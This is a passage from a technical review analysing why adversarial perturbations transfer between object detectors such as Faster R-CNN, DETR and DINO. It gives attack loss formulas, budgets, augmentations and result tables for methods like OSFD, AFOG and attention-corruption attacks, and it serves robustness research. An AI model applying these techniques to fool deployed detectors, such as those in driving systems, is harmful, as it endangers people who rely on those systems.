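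| Source detectors | RetinaNet | FreeAnchor | Libra R-CNN | FoveaBox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 31.3 | 40.4 | 31.2 | 29.8 |
| Adding YOLOv3 | 53.2 | 57.4 | 56.6 | 47.2 |
| Adding FCOS | 63.1 | 66.6 | 62.0 | 57.3 |
| Adding Grid R-CNN | 68.7 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 67.6 |
| Adding SSD | 68.9 | 77.6 | 70.2 | 68.4 |

When Faster R-CNN was the only source model, the attack succeeded almost equally often on RetinaNet, Libra R-CNN and FoveaBox. Sharing the source's two-stage design did not make Libra R-CNN more vulnerable, and having no anchors did not protect FoveaBox.

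The later rows are not pure transfer, because the attack could query the target up to five times to adjust the weight of each source, but they still help show whether anchors matter. Adding the anchor-free FCOS raised the success rate by about 10 points on both the anchor-free FoveaBox and the anchor-based RetinaNet. The gain should have been mainly on FoveaBox if misleading an anchor-free target required an anchor-free source. Adding the two-stage Grid R-CNN then raised the rate by another 10 points on FoveaBox, more than on Libra R-CNN, which is also two-stage. Adding the dense-anchor SSD made little difference to any target except FreeAnchor. The order of the additions may affect these gains, since later sources have less room to improve the attack.

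Cai and colleagues did not design this as a test of anchors, so the targets may differ in other ways. But detectors with the same type of backbone give similar results. Winter and colleagues found that OSFD perturbations made on YOLOv3 reduced the mAP of Faster R-CNN and the anchor-free FCOS by about the same proportion. Perturbations made on CenterNet also damaged Faster R-CNN about as much as they damaged other CenterNets.

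### Are two-stage detectors poor sources?

Faster R-CNN was a poor source of transferable perturbations in the TOG tests on PASCAL VOC, but not in the LGP tests on COCO. If a two-stage design made perturbations too specialised to transfer, Faster R-CNN should be a poor source in every study.

In TransRPN's comparison of losses, perturbations computed on the same ResNet-50 RPN reduced the VGG16 SSD's mAP by 5% or 49%, depending on the loss. Calling a detector a good or bad source therefore makes little sense without naming the attack. But the loss explains only part of the disagreement between results, because LGP transferred well from Faster R-CNN while attacking its outputs.

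### The comparisons nobody has made

Winter and colleagues classify detectors by stages and anchors separately, which gives four combinations. Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet, FCOS and Sparse R-CNN each exemplify one. None of the transfer experiments above trains all four with the same backbone, images and schedule. Without a two-stage detector that lacks anchors, such as Sparse R-CNN, it is hard to tell whether an effect comes from the second stage or from the anchors that usually accompany it.

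Anchor layout also needs a direct test. Researchers could train copies of RetinaNet that differ only in the sizes and shapes of their anchors, along with copies that have identical anchors but different starting weights. If layout affects transfer, perturbations should transfer better between the copies with identical anchors than between those with different anchors.

Re-pooling would be easier to isolate because the comparison can be made within one trained Faster R-CNN. Researchers could attack it with perturbations made on a one-stage detector, then measure how many objects the RPN's proposals still cover and how many the second stage still classifies correctly. They could also give the second stage the perturbed features but with proposals from the clean image. If it still failed, the failure would come from the features rather than the choice of regions.

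## Does set-based transformer decoding explain resistance?

Set-based decoding does not explain why some target detectors resist transferred perturbations. When the perturbations come from image classifiers, which have no detection head, DETR and Deformable DETR lose more accuracy than Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet. There is better evidence that DETR's design can make perturbations generated on a DETR work mainly against other DETRs, but this depends on which of the source model's losses the attacker uses.

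### The "no such surface" argument

In August 2026, Jayasundara and colleagues argued that attacks built for convolutional detectors target region proposals, anchors or objectness scores, and that transformer-based detectors "expose no such surface". DETR has no dense map of objectness scores and no NMS, so on this view the older attacks have nothing to target. Yahn, Tekin and colleagues (2025) similarly write in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* that perturbations computed on one detector work poorly on one with a different architecture.

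The argument applies to computing a perturbation on DETR, but not to transferring one from another detector. DAG and RAP can't run on DETR because they attack region proposals, which it doesn't have. A transferred perturbation only has to change DETR's features enough to spoil its predictions, whatever form they take.

The figures behind the argument are also second-hand. Yahn and colleagues copied the results for five surrogate attacks (RAD, GHFD, UEA, DAG and RAP) from an earlier paper and labelled the two targets "DETR-R50" and "Swin". Jayasundara and colleagues reprinted the Swin results under the name "DINO". Swin is a backbone, and many detectors that use it are two-stage. If the earlier paper tested one of those, the small losses of 11% to 26% listed for DINO were measured on a detector without set-based decoding.

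### What matching, attention and queries could each do

Three parts of DETR's design could affect transfer, and they work at different points.

DETR uses one-to-one matching only during training, so matching can affect resistance only through what the network learned. It trains the queries not to duplicate one another. This could make DETR easier to attack, because it has no spare boxes on an object, unlike SSD with its overlapping anchors.

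Encoder attention combines information from different parts of the image. In DETR, each position $t$ in the backbone's grid receives a weighted sum over all $S$ positions:

$$o_t = \sum_{s=1}^{S} A_{ts}\, v_s$$

Here $v_s$ is computed from the features at position $s$, and the weights $A_{ts}$ add up to 1. Averaging over many positions might dilute a perturbation, but the weights also depend on the image, so a perturbation that changes them could spread damage from one position to the rest.

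The decoder queries are the same for every image, so a perturbation cannot change them. However, the decoder uses them to attend to the encoder's output, which a perturbation can corrupt.

None of these parts clearly predicts resistance.

### AFOG works on both kinds of detector

AFOG, the attack that Yahn and colleagues introduced, shows how little an attacker needs to know about the head. It multiplies a perturbation $P$ by a map $A$ that gives each pixel a weight:

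$$x_k = \Pi_{x,\epsilon}\big(x + A_k \odot P_k\big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and $\Pi$ keeps the result within the budget. The map starts with every weight at 1, and the perturbation starts as random noise. At each of ten steps, AFOG computes a loss by comparing the detector's boxes and classes with those the detector predicted for the clean image, then uses the gradient of that loss to update both the perturbation and the map. The paper calls the map "attention", but it is part of the attack and is separate from the detector's own attention layers.

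AFOG also runs on convolutional detectors because its loss uses only boxes and classes. With a budget of 8 levels and full access to each detector, it left YOLOv3, SSD300 and Faster R-CNN with less than 3 mAP on PASCAL VOC. The learned map reduced the mAP that remained after the attack by an average of 15% across the transformer-based detectors, so an ordinary iterative attack would already have caused most of the drop in mAP.

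Yahn and colleagues also built a vanishing version, which pushes the detector towards detecting no objects, and a fabrication version, which treats all its predictions as certain. The table gives COCO mAP for seven of the twelve transformer-based detectors they tested.

| Detector | Clean | AFOG | Vanishing | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 9.8 |
| DETR, ResNet-101 | 43.5 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 11.3 |
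| Deformable DETR | 44.5 | 4.8 | 1.5 | 7.1 |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 49.2 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 6.3 |
| DINO, Swin-L | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 8.6 |
| DINO, EVA | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 8.7 |
| DETA | 62.9 | 25.6 | 3.7 | 4.3 |

The vanishing attack directly tests whether the lack of an objectness map protects a detector. It reduced all twelve detectors to 5.1 mAP or less, so the "no object" class gives attackers an effective substitute target. These results apply to the image size the attack used, and Winter and colleagues found that resizing can undo much of AFOG's effect.

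DETA, a 2022 detector, offers a rough check on whether one-to-one matching and the absence of NMS make a detector robust. It drops one-to-one matching, trains several predictions per object as conventional detectors do, and brings back NMS. DETA kept 41% of its mAP under AFOG, the largest share of the twelve detectors, whereas it should have been among the easiest to attack if those two features provided robustness. AFOG's vanishing version removed 94% of its mAP, so DETA's advantage depended on the attacker's choice of loss.

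These white-box results show that detectors with set-based decoding are not inherently robust, but they don't measure how these detectors respond to perturbations crafted on other models.

### Perturbations made without a detection head

Perturbations made on a source model with no detection head can't be tuned to proposals, anchors or queries, so any consistent difference in how well they transfer to different targets must come from the targets.

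Aich, Ta and colleagues (2022) provide such a control in *GAMA*. They trained a generator, a network that perturbs clean images, to mislead a classifier that lists the objects in a photograph. The generator learns to push the classifier's intermediate features away from those of the clean image. Training also uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to push the perturbed features away from CLIP's representation of the image and towards its representation of an unrelated phrase, such as "car and bicycle" for a photograph of a sofa and a bottle. The perturbation budget was 10 levels.

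They then tested the images on four COCO detectors from the MMDetection library, measuring mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper states that Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet have ResNet-50 backbones but does not give the backbones of DETR and Deformable DETR. MMDetection's standard versions of those two also use a ResNet-50, so all four detectors probably have the same backbone.

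The table combines the main results with those in the supplementary material. Brackets show the relative mAP drop.

| Classifier and generator's training images | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet | DETR | Deformable DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.582 | 0.554 | 0.607 | 0.633 |
| VGG19, COCO | 0.246 (58%) | 0.214 (61%) | 0.134 (78%) | 0.155 (76%) |
| ResNet-152, COCO | 0.154 (74%) | 0.128 (77%) | 0.086 (86%) | 0.100 (84%) |
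| DenseNet-169, COCO | 0.078 (87%) | 0.064 (88%) | 0.037 (94%) | 0.047 (93%) |
| VGG19, VOC | 0.234 (60%) | 0.207 (63%) | 0.117 (81%) | 0.122 (81%) |
| ResNet-152, VOC | 0.172 (70%) | 0.138 (75%) | 0.080 (87%) | 0.095 (85%) |

Both DETR-style detectors started with higher scores than the convolutional detectors and ended with lower ones in every row. Aich and colleagues got the same result with four older generator attacks that don't use CLIP. This comparison matters because CLIP's image encoder is a transformer, which might have favoured perturbations that work on transformers. Across all 25 combinations of attack, classifier and training images, DETR and Deformable DETR each lost a larger share of their mAP than either convolutional detector. The gap between the less affected DETR-style detector and the more affected convolutional detector ranged from under 1 percentage point to 18.

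Image size is an unlikely explanation, because MMDetection normally tests all four detectors at the same size. A missing feature pyramid doesn't explain the pattern on its own either, because Deformable DETR uses several resolutions and lost nearly as much as DETR, which uses only the backbone's coarsest features. The lack of spare boxes would fit the pattern, since one-to-one matching trains both detectors to report each object once. Something in their training would also fit, since it usually takes many more epochs than Faster R-CNN's. The experiment doesn't separate these last two explanations.

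The same data also allow a comparison of detectors with and without region proposals. RetinaNet, which has none, lost more than Faster R-CNN in 24 of the 25 combinations, but never by more than six points. The difference was similarly small in the driving-image experiment by Chen and colleagues.

A second attack that uses source models without a detection head, GALD, supports the same conclusion. According to Yahn and colleagues, GALD computes its perturbations on transformer-based image classifiers. It halved DETR-R50's mAP.

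### Why DINO's resistance needs another cause

In Winter and colleagues' benchmark, DINO with a Swin-L backbone resisted transferred perturbations, but DETR lost more performance than most of the convolutional detectors that weren't used to generate the attacks. Both models have one-to-one matching, a transformer encoder and decoder queries, so these features can't explain the difference in resistance.

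Deformable attention alone doesn't explain why DINO with Swin-L is resistant. DINO has it and DETR doesn't, but Deformable DETR also has it and was almost as vulnerable as DETR to the classifier-made perturbations. DINO with a ResNet-50 also lost 64% to 75% of its AP to perturbations made on DETR-R50. The Swin-L version's resistance must come from something these detectors lack, or from the particular combination of features in that model.

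Set-based decoding is also not necessary for resistance. The convolutional YOLOX lost no more than about 12% under two of Winter and colleagues' attacks. Removing NMS alone seems to add little resistance, as YOLOv10n, which doesn't use NMS, was barely harder to mislead with a printed texture than YOLOv8n.

### An attack on every decoder layer

DETR's decoder has several layers, and training applies the detection loss to the predictions from each one. Nazeri and colleagues designed an attack that uses these intermediate losses when DETR is the source detector.

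The attack first takes a single gradient step to lower the true classes' scores at every decoder layer. Starting from this slightly changed image $x$, it then runs up to 200 steps of an extended Carlini-Wagner attack, which minimises

$$\omega_1\|x'-x\|_2^2 + \omega_2\, c\, f(x') - \omega_3\Big(J_{\text{box}}^{\text{out}} + \sum_{k=1}^{N} J_{\text{box}}^{k}\Big) - \omega_4\Big(J_{\text{IoU}}^{\text{out}} + \sum_{k=1}^{N} J_{\text{IoU}}^{k}\Big)$$

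The first term keeps the perturbation small. The second, $f$, falls as a wrong class overtakes the true one in the final output. The two $J$ terms measure errors in box coordinates and box overlap, in the final output and at each decoder layer $k$. They are subtracted because the attack tries to increase those errors. The weights $\omega$ are chosen by search.

Comparing it with the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack gives an idea of what the extra terms do. The table shows how much AP each COCO detector lost to perturbations made on DETR-R50, calculated from the published transfer rates (in brackets).

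| Attack | DETR-R50 (source) | DETR-R50-DC5 | DETR-R101 | DETR-R101-DC5 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.315 | 0.312 (99.1%) | 0.282 (89.5%) | 0.252 (80.0%) | 0.210 (66.7%) |
| With decoder-layer losses | 0.336 | 0.334 (99.5%) | 0.322 (95.8%) | 0.293 (87.1%) | 0.146 (43.5%) |

The new attack did more damage to all four DETRs and about 30% less to Faster R-CNN. A weaker perturbation would have done less damage to every detector, so the attack seems to have become more specific to DETRs. Nazeri and colleagues expected this because the intermediate losses have no close counterpart in Faster R-CNN.

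However, the new attack adds the initial step, the box losses and the intermediate layers all at once, and it uses a different constant $c$. Faster R-CNN also has box losses, so the intermediate layers are the most likely cause, but Nazeri and colleagues did not test the attack without these layers. They also tested transfer from only one source to one convolutional detector.

RAP's perturbations transferred poorly even between Faster R-CNNs, so this kind of specificity is not unique to transformers. Perturbations from DETR-R50 did transfer well within the DETR family, perhaps because the four DETRs share a training recipe as well as a decoder.

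### An attack on encoder attention

Jayasundara and colleagues attacked the encoder instead. Before turning attention into weights, DETR computes a raw score, or logit, $Z_{ts}$ for how strongly position $t$ should draw on position $s$. The attack runs the clean image through the detector, keeps the detections that score above 0.5, and selects the set $\mathcal{O}$ of positions inside their boxes. For these positions it writes down a corrupted set of logits, $Z^\star$. It then uses PGD to find a perturbation that brings the real logits as close as possible to the corrupted ones:

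$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \frac{1}{n_h |\mathcal{O}|\, S} \sum_{m=1}^{n_h} \sum_{t \in \mathcal{O}} \sum_{s=1}^{S} \Big(Z_{ts}^{(m)}(x+\delta) - Z_{ts}^{\star(m)}\Big)^2$$

The index $m$ runs over the encoder layer's $n_h$ attention heads, each of which computes its own set of weights. The objective contains no boxes, classes or queries. DINO's deformable attention samples only a few points per position, so the attack on DINO corrupts the weights on those points.

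Jayasundara and colleagues tried four ways of corrupting attention logits, with a budget of 8 levels and ten steps. Dispersion makes all logits equal, so attention spreads evenly. Re-ranking reverses their order, and permutation shuffles them. Peak suppression gives the highest value to the position that had the lowest and flattens the rest. The table gives COCO mAP.

| Attack | DINO, Swin-L | DETR, ResNet-50 |
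|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8 | 42.1 |
| Random noise | 56.2 | 39.9 |
| AFOG | 7.3 | 4.1 |
| Re-ranking | 1.44 | 1.28 |
| Peak suppression | 1.59 | 2.48 |
| Dispersion | 4.73 | 0.97 |
| Permutation | 9.22 | 2.58 |

The headline results, 0.97 for DETR and 1.44 for DINO, come from the corruption that worked best on each detector. The attack still beat AFOG when it used dispersion on both detectors.

Jayasundara and colleagues' conclusion that the weakness lies in the attention structure itself goes further than their evidence, which is that all four corruptions succeeded. A perturbation can reach the attention logits only by changing the backbone's features, which also feed everything else in the detector. When the attack targeted only the first encoder layer, whose logits come almost directly from the backbone, it still cut DETR to 3.60 mAP. Random noise is too weak a control because it isn't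 optimised to change anything. A better control would be a perturbation with the same budget, optimised to move the backbone's features towards an arbitrary target.

Both this paper and the AFOG paper show that DETR's attention maps lose their structure when an attack succeeds. In two cases where AFOG failed, the maps stayed intact. Damaged features would spoil both the maps and the detections, so this pattern doesn't establish that one caused the other.

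The transfer results suggest that the detectors share a weakness in their features. When transferred between DETR and DINO, both with a ResNet-50 backbone, the attack's perturbations removed 71% to 75% of the target's mAP in either direction, more than AFOG's did. The two detectors calculate attention differently. DETR compares every pair of positions, while DINO predicts the weights from each position's own features. A perturbation that depended on one of these calculations should have transferred poorly to the other detector. Both detectors use the same type of backbone. Testing a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 would have helped show whether the backbone explains the transfer, but Jayasundara and colleagues tested no convolutional detector.

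Patches are a clearer case of an attack tied to one form of attention. Some work by drawing the attention of nearly every position to the patch. Jayasundara and colleagues point out that this fails with deformable attention because no single position is available to all the others. In *Adversarial Attention Deficit*, Alam and colleagues (2025) therefore used two patches, one to redirect attention and another to receive it, and reduced AP on COCO to zero. *Localized Query Attack Toward Transformer-Based Visible Object Detectors* (2026) extends the approach to the attention between decoder queries and the image.

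### How specific are perturbations made on DETRs?

Set-based decoding gives an attacker extra quantities to optimise, and optimising them can make a perturbation more specific to DETRs. The best measurement of this effect is a drop in the transfer rate to Faster R-CNN from 66.7% to 43.5%, though it comes from a single comparison. The effect can't explain the whole gap between detector families, because PGD used only DETR's final class loss and still transferred about half as often to Faster R-CNN as to other DETRs.

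Some of that remaining gap may come from the decoder, since even the final class loss passes its gradient back through every decoder layer. That could also help explain why DETR-style sources were the weakest in Li and colleagues' tests. But AdvSerial's texture made on Deformable DETR succeeded against YOLO models about three-quarters of the time, so perturbations made on a set-based detector can transfer to other detectors.

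## Do backbones, training and the attack explain the gaps better than the detection head?

Backbones and the choice of attack explain the gaps better than the detection head does. Perturbations transfer well between detectors with similar backbones, even when their heads are very different, and changing only the attack's augmentation can raise a target's loss by about 50 percentage points. The most resistant detectors tend to be newer, larger and more accurate, so it is harder to say why they resist.

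### The benchmark results grouped by backbone

The table groups the seven detectors in Winter and colleagues' benchmark by backbone. It shows the range of relative mAP drops (in percent) for each group, excluding detectors used as a source for the attack.

| Backbone | Detectors | Clean mAP | EBAD, queried YOLOv3 | OSFD on Faster R-CNN (ResNet-50) | OSFD on Mask R-CNN (Swin-T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
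| ResNet-50 | FCOS, Faster R-CNN, DETR | 78.9–80.3 | 39.0–53.9 | 93.4–96.7 | 88.7–89.8 |
| Darknet-53 or CSPNet | YOLOv3, YOLOX | 75.8–87.5 | 12.1 | 70.2–70.4 | 67.3–76.1 |
| Swin | Mask R-CNN, DINO | 86.9–89.6 | 4.5–17.1 | 15.4–77.6 | 40.2 |

FCOS and DETR lost far more under EBAD than the other three targets. Those three are a two-stage detector, the convolutional YOLOX and a DETR-style detector, so neither the detection head nor a transformer backbone separates the two groups.

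Clean accuracy predicts the EBAD results almost as well. Detectors with higher clean mAP lose less, with only FCOS and DETR out of order. The same is true of the other version of EBAD and both versions of CAA. For OSFD perturbations made on YOLOv3, the order of the six other detectors exactly matches their order by clean accuracy.

However, accuracy does not predict YOLOv3's loss. YOLOv3 is the least accurate of the seven detectors, but it lost only 70% of its mAP to OSFD perturbations made on Faster R-CNN, while the two detectors that share Faster R-CNN's backbone lost 93% to 97%. PhantomSponges is another exception, since YOLOX lost slightly more to it than any other detector did.

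Changing the source detector gives further evidence that the backbone affects transfer. DINO's loss rose from 15% to 40% when the source changed from Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 to Mask R-CNN with a Swin-T, a smaller version of DINO's Swin-L. FCOS and DETR both lost less after the change, which suggests that Mask R-CNN is not just a better source overall.

These results still can't explain DINO's resistance. DINO is the most accurate of the seven detectors, one of the newest, and the one with the largest backbone, a Swin-L. Swin-L backbones are also usually pretrained on a much larger image dataset than ResNet-50 is. The benchmark can't separate the effects of these factors because it has no highly accurate detector with a ResNet-50 and no weak one with a Swin.

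### What happens to DINO with a ResNet-50?

DINO is also available with a ResNet-50, so the backbone can be changed while the DETR-style head is kept. *AugTrans* (Pandey, Mi and colleagues, 2026) tested perturbations made on a convolutional detector against DETR and DINO, both with a ResNet-50. On COCO, AP fell to 2.8 for DETR and 5.4 for DINO. These detectors usually score about 42 and 49 on clean images, so both lost roughly nine-tenths of their accuracy.

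The attack differs from those in the benchmark, and a very strong attack can hide differences between targets. But DINO with a ResNet-50 was also vulnerable in the transfer tests by Jayasundara and colleagues, so its head alone does not explain the Swin-L version's resistance.

### How OSFD distorts features

Ding, Chen and colleagues introduced OSFD, the attack that transferred best in the benchmark, in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection Using Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion* (AAAI 2024). They reasoned that an attack on backbone features should transfer better than one on predictions, because detectors often have similar or identical backbones but their heads vary widely.

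A detector's backbone produces strong responses where there are objects and weak ones elsewhere. OSFD tries to weaken the responses on an object and strengthen those just around it. It does this by maximising

$$L_{\text{OSFD}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{N_i} \sum_{j=1}^{N_i} \big(F_{ij}(T(x')) - k\,F_{ij}(x)\big)^2$$

Here $F_{ij}$ is the $j$-th of $N_i$ feature values at stage $i$ of the backbone, $x$ is the original image, and $x'$ is the perturbed one. $T$ is a random alteration of the perturbed image, and $k$ is a constant that Ding and colleagues set to 3.

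Suppose a feature on a parked car has the value 10. The loss uses the squared difference between the perturbed image's value, which also starts at about 10, and three times the original value, or 30. This squared difference starts at about 400. Lowering the feature to 5 would increase it to 625, while raising the feature to 15 would reduce it to 225, so the attack lowers the feature.

Just beside the car, the original feature is 0. If $T$ rotates the perturbed image slightly, the edge of the car may land there and produce a value of 4. Three times 0 is still 0, so the attack can increase the difference by raising the 4. The attack therefore weakens the response on the car and strengthens it around the edges, which can hide the car and produce false boxes nearby.

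The alteration $T$ is either a rotation of up to 7 degrees around a point near the centre of an object or of the image, or a resize that depends on an object's size. A blur follows either one. Without these alterations, the perturbed features line up with the originals, and the loss mostly suppresses features everywhere.

### Why this should reduce the influence of the head

Leaving the alteration $T$ aside, the gradient that any of these attacks follows has two parts:

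$$\nabla_x L = \left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_F L$$

The first part describes how the pixels change the backbone's features, and the second describes which changes in the features would increase the loss. In an output-level attack such as TOG, the second part comes from the source detector's head, so the perturbation concentrates on the features that matter most to that head. In OSFD, the second part depends only on the difference between the two sets of features, so it doesn't involve the head's weights.

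The source detector's head can still influence transfer indirectly, because the backbone learned its features while training with that head. The target detector's head matters too, since it may be more or less robust to damaged features.

### OSFD and TOG across eight detectors

Ding and colleagues made perturbations on four detectors and tested them on eight, using 2,000 PASCAL VOC images padded to 800 by 800 pixels. All the detectors were trained on COCO. Each attack ran for 200 steps and could change each pixel by at most 5 levels. TOG also used two common methods for improving transfer: momentum, which carries over part of the earlier gradients, and DIM, which randomly resizes and pads the image at each step.

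The table shows their results converted to relative mAP drops in percent, with the source in bold. VFNet is an anchor-free one-stage detector, and YOLOF is a one-stage detector that uses a single feature map.

| Attack and source | VFNet, ResNet-50 | YOLOF, ResNet-50 | FCOS, ResNet-50 | DETR, ResNet-50 | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | Mask R-CNN, Swin | YOLOv3, Darknet-53 | YOLOX, CSPDarknet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
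| TOG, YOLOv3 | 43 | 44 | 45 | 41 | 40 | 32 | **99** | 45 |
| TOG, VFNet | **99** | 78 | 82 | 93 | 73 | 43 | 46 | 44 |
| TOG, Faster R-CNN | 94 | 95 | 96 | 91 | **100** | 61 | 67 | 53 |
| TOG, Mask R-CNN | 84 | 81 | 83 | 83 | 78 | **100** | 75 | 76 |
| OSFD, YOLOv3 | 84 | 84 | 83 | 82 | 79 | 74 | **100** | 84 |
| OSFD, VFNet | **100** | 99 | 99 | 100 | 98 | 87 | 88 | 83 |
| OSFD, Faster R-CNN | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | **100** | 88 | 91 | 80 |
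| OSFD, Mask R-CNN | 95 | 89 | 93 | 95 | 91 | **100** | 93 | 84 |

The effect of the backbone is clearest under TOG, even though TOG attacks the source's predictions. Perturbations made on VFNet removed 73% to 93% of the mAP of the other detectors with ResNet backbones, but only 43% to 46% of the mAP of the rest. DETR lost the most, though its head is very different from VFNet's. Perturbations made on Faster R-CNN produced the same split between ResNet detectors and the rest.

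Clean accuracy can't explain this split. VFNet and Mask R-CNN had almost the same clean mAP, at 66.2 and 65.6, but TOG perturbations made on Faster R-CNN cut VFNet's mAP by 94% and Mask R-CNN's by 61%. When the perturbations were made on YOLOv3, whose backbone resembles neither of theirs, the two reductions differed by only 11 percentage points. YOLOv3 was the least accurate of the eight detectors, but it was among those that lost least when the perturbations were made on a detector with a ResNet backbone.

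Input size is an unlikely explanation too. YOLOv3 and YOLOX normally use smaller inputs than the ResNet detectors, so resizing might have weakened the perturbations for them. But Mask R-CNN normally uses the same input size as Faster R-CNN, and it also lost much less than the ResNet detectors.

Perturbations can transfer well between backbones that aren't identical. Faster R-CNN had a ResNet-101 here, which can't have started from the same weights as a ResNet-50, yet its perturbations removed over 90% of the mAP of every ResNet-50 detector. A similar structure seems to be enough, though similar pre-training may also be needed.

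But a related backbone doesn't always increase transfer. YOLOX's CSPDarknet backbone is from the same Darknet family as YOLOv3's, but YOLOX lost no more to TOG perturbations made on YOLOv3 than FCOS did. Studies also differ on which direction of transfer is stronger between convolutional and transformer backbones. Perturbations made on the Swin Mask R-CNN worked well on every detector here, whereas those made on a Swin Faster R-CNN transferred relatively weakly in Chen and colleagues' driving-image experiment. That experiment used ordinary PGD without random resizing, which may explain some of the difference.

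### Is it the features or the augmentation?

OSFD beat TOG on every target, but it also used its own image alterations. For a fairer comparison, Ding and colleagues ran OSFD with the same DIM augmentation as the other attacks. They also tested two older feature-level attacks, NRDM and FDA. NRDM pushes the features away from their original values, which is equivalent to OSFD with $k = 1$. FDA suppresses features above the average across channels and amplifies those below it.

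The table gives the average mAP that remained on the seven detectors other than the source. Lower values mean better transfer.

| Source | TOG | NRDM | FDA | OSFD with DIM | OSFD with its own alterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 37.3 | 27.2 | 32.9 | 15.0 | 11.8 |
| VFNet | 21.5 | 13.8 | 7.9 | 5.1 | 4.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | 13.0 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| Mask R-CNN | 12.3 | 12.3 | 43.7 | 8.5 | 5.4 |

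With the same augmentation, OSFD still transferred better than TOG from all four source models. This is good evidence that OSFD's loss function improves transfer, although the two attacks' perturbations may not have been equally visible. Winter and colleagues later found that OSFD changes images more than its small pixel limit suggests.

Attacking features does not by itself make an attack transfer well. TOG transferred worse than NRDM from only two of the four sources, although Ding and colleagues write that it generally does worse. It transferred better than NRDM from Faster R-CNN and equally well from Mask R-CNN. FDA hardly transferred from Mask R-CNN, and left even Mask R-CNN itself with 8.8 mAP.

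Ding and colleagues tested what the alterations contribute in an ablation on Faster R-CNN, removing them all and keeping only the feature loss and momentum. The table gives relative mAP drops in percent.

| OSFD on Faster R-CNN | Four ResNet-50 detectors | Mask R-CNN, Swin | YOLOv3 | YOLOX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without alterations | 91–95 | 39 | 42 | 30 |
| With alterations | 99–100 | 88 | 91 | 80 |

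Without rotation, resizing and blur, the perturbations worked almost as well on the ResNet detectors but lost more than half their effect on the others. So the feature loss excludes the source's detection head, but the perturbation still depends on the source's type of backbone, and the alterations reduce that dependence. Rotation contributed the most. Without it, the average remaining mAP rose from 3.9 to 6.2, compared with 4.8 without resizing and 4.6 without blur.

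*AugTrans* develops the same idea by rotating the image around objects by angles that increase during the attack, resizing it according to the size of the largest objects, and adding noise. Pandey and colleagues report that this reduced YOLOv5s from 32.6 AP to 2.06, while T-SEA, an earlier attack whose alterations ignore where the objects are, reduced it to 8.6.

The Relevance Attack on Detectors (RAD), from 2020, was an earlier attempt to attack something that detectors have in common. It targets relevance maps, which show the parts of an image that a detector relied on for its predictions. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the RAD paper reported that these maps are similar across detectors. Because a relevance map is computed backwards from a detector's output, the source detector's head still affects the perturbation, unlike in OSFD. RAD's pixel budget was also over three times OSFD's.

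### A survey that found little benefit from matching backbones

Nguyen and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about backbones in a survey that first appeared in August 2024. They ran EBAD with one source at a time on 500 COCO images, using seven detectors, a budget of 10 levels and up to ten queries to the target. With one source, EBAD has no weights to adjust between queries, so the results should be close to plain transfer.

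The table gives the relative mAP drop in percent. GLIP is a detector also trained to match image regions with text. The bottom row, from a separate test on 5,000 images, shows the effect of random noise with the same budget.

| Source | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | FCOS, ResNet-50 | DETR, ResNet-50 | YOLOv3, Darknet-53 | YOLOv3, MobileNet | GLIP, Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
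| Faster R-CNN | **17.4** | 19.1 | 6.6 | 7.4 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| RetinaNet | 14.0 | **27.4** | 7.7 | 8.8 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| FCOS | 10.0 | 10.5 | **18.3** | 7.2 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| DETR | 9.0 | 11.3 | 6.9 | **8.0** | 4.9 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| YOLOv3, Darknet-53 | 10.2 | 10.3 | 6.1 | 8.0 | **22.8** | 7.6 | 5.2 |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet | 7.8 | 7.1 | 6.6 | 8.2 | 6.2 | **43.4** | 4.9 |
| GLIP | 8.8 | 8.4 | 5.9 | 7.5 | 4.9 | 4.2 | **14.9** |
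| Random noise | 5.9 | 5.8 | 4.4 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 3.3–4.1 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a matching backbone generally helps transfer but does not guarantee an improvement. On average, RetinaNet lost 13.6% to attacks from the other ResNet-50 sources and 8.6% to attacks from the rest. The corresponding losses were 11.0% and 8.9% for Faster R-CNN, and 7.1% and 6.2% for FCOS. DETR showed no difference.

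However, the attack was too weak to show whether a shared backbone helps it transfer. DETR lost 7% to 9% of its mAP whichever detector was the source, only slightly more than the 5.5% it lost to random noise. EBAD removed only 8% even when DETR itself was the source, whereas AFOG removed about 90% of DETR's mAP on COCO.

One reason for the weakness is that EBAD did not use its full perturbation budget. Nguyen and colleagues found that the average perturbation started near the limit of 10 levels and shrank to about 5 over several iterations. As a result, some single-query attacks did slightly more damage than the ten-query versions. Winter and colleagues used EBAD with a budget of 30 levels, which helps explain why they measured much larger losses.

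One result in the matrix does not fit the backbone explanation. Perturbations made on Faster R-CNN removed 19% of RetinaNet's mAP but less than 7% of FCOS's, although all three detectors have a ResNet-50. RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN both use anchors and FCOS doesn't, so the head could be responsible. But in tests by Ding and colleagues, TOG perturbations made on Faster R-CNN removed 96% of FCOS's mAP, so any protection from being anchor-free fails against a stronger attack.

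### White-box and black-box robustness

A detector that an attacker can easily fool with full access may still resist perturbations made on other detectors. Of the seven detectors Nguyen and colleagues tested, YOLOv3 with a MobileNet backbone lost the most to its own perturbations (43%) and the least to those made on the others (4.4% on average). Across all seven, the correlation between the two losses is about −0.2, which is too weak to mean much with so few detectors.

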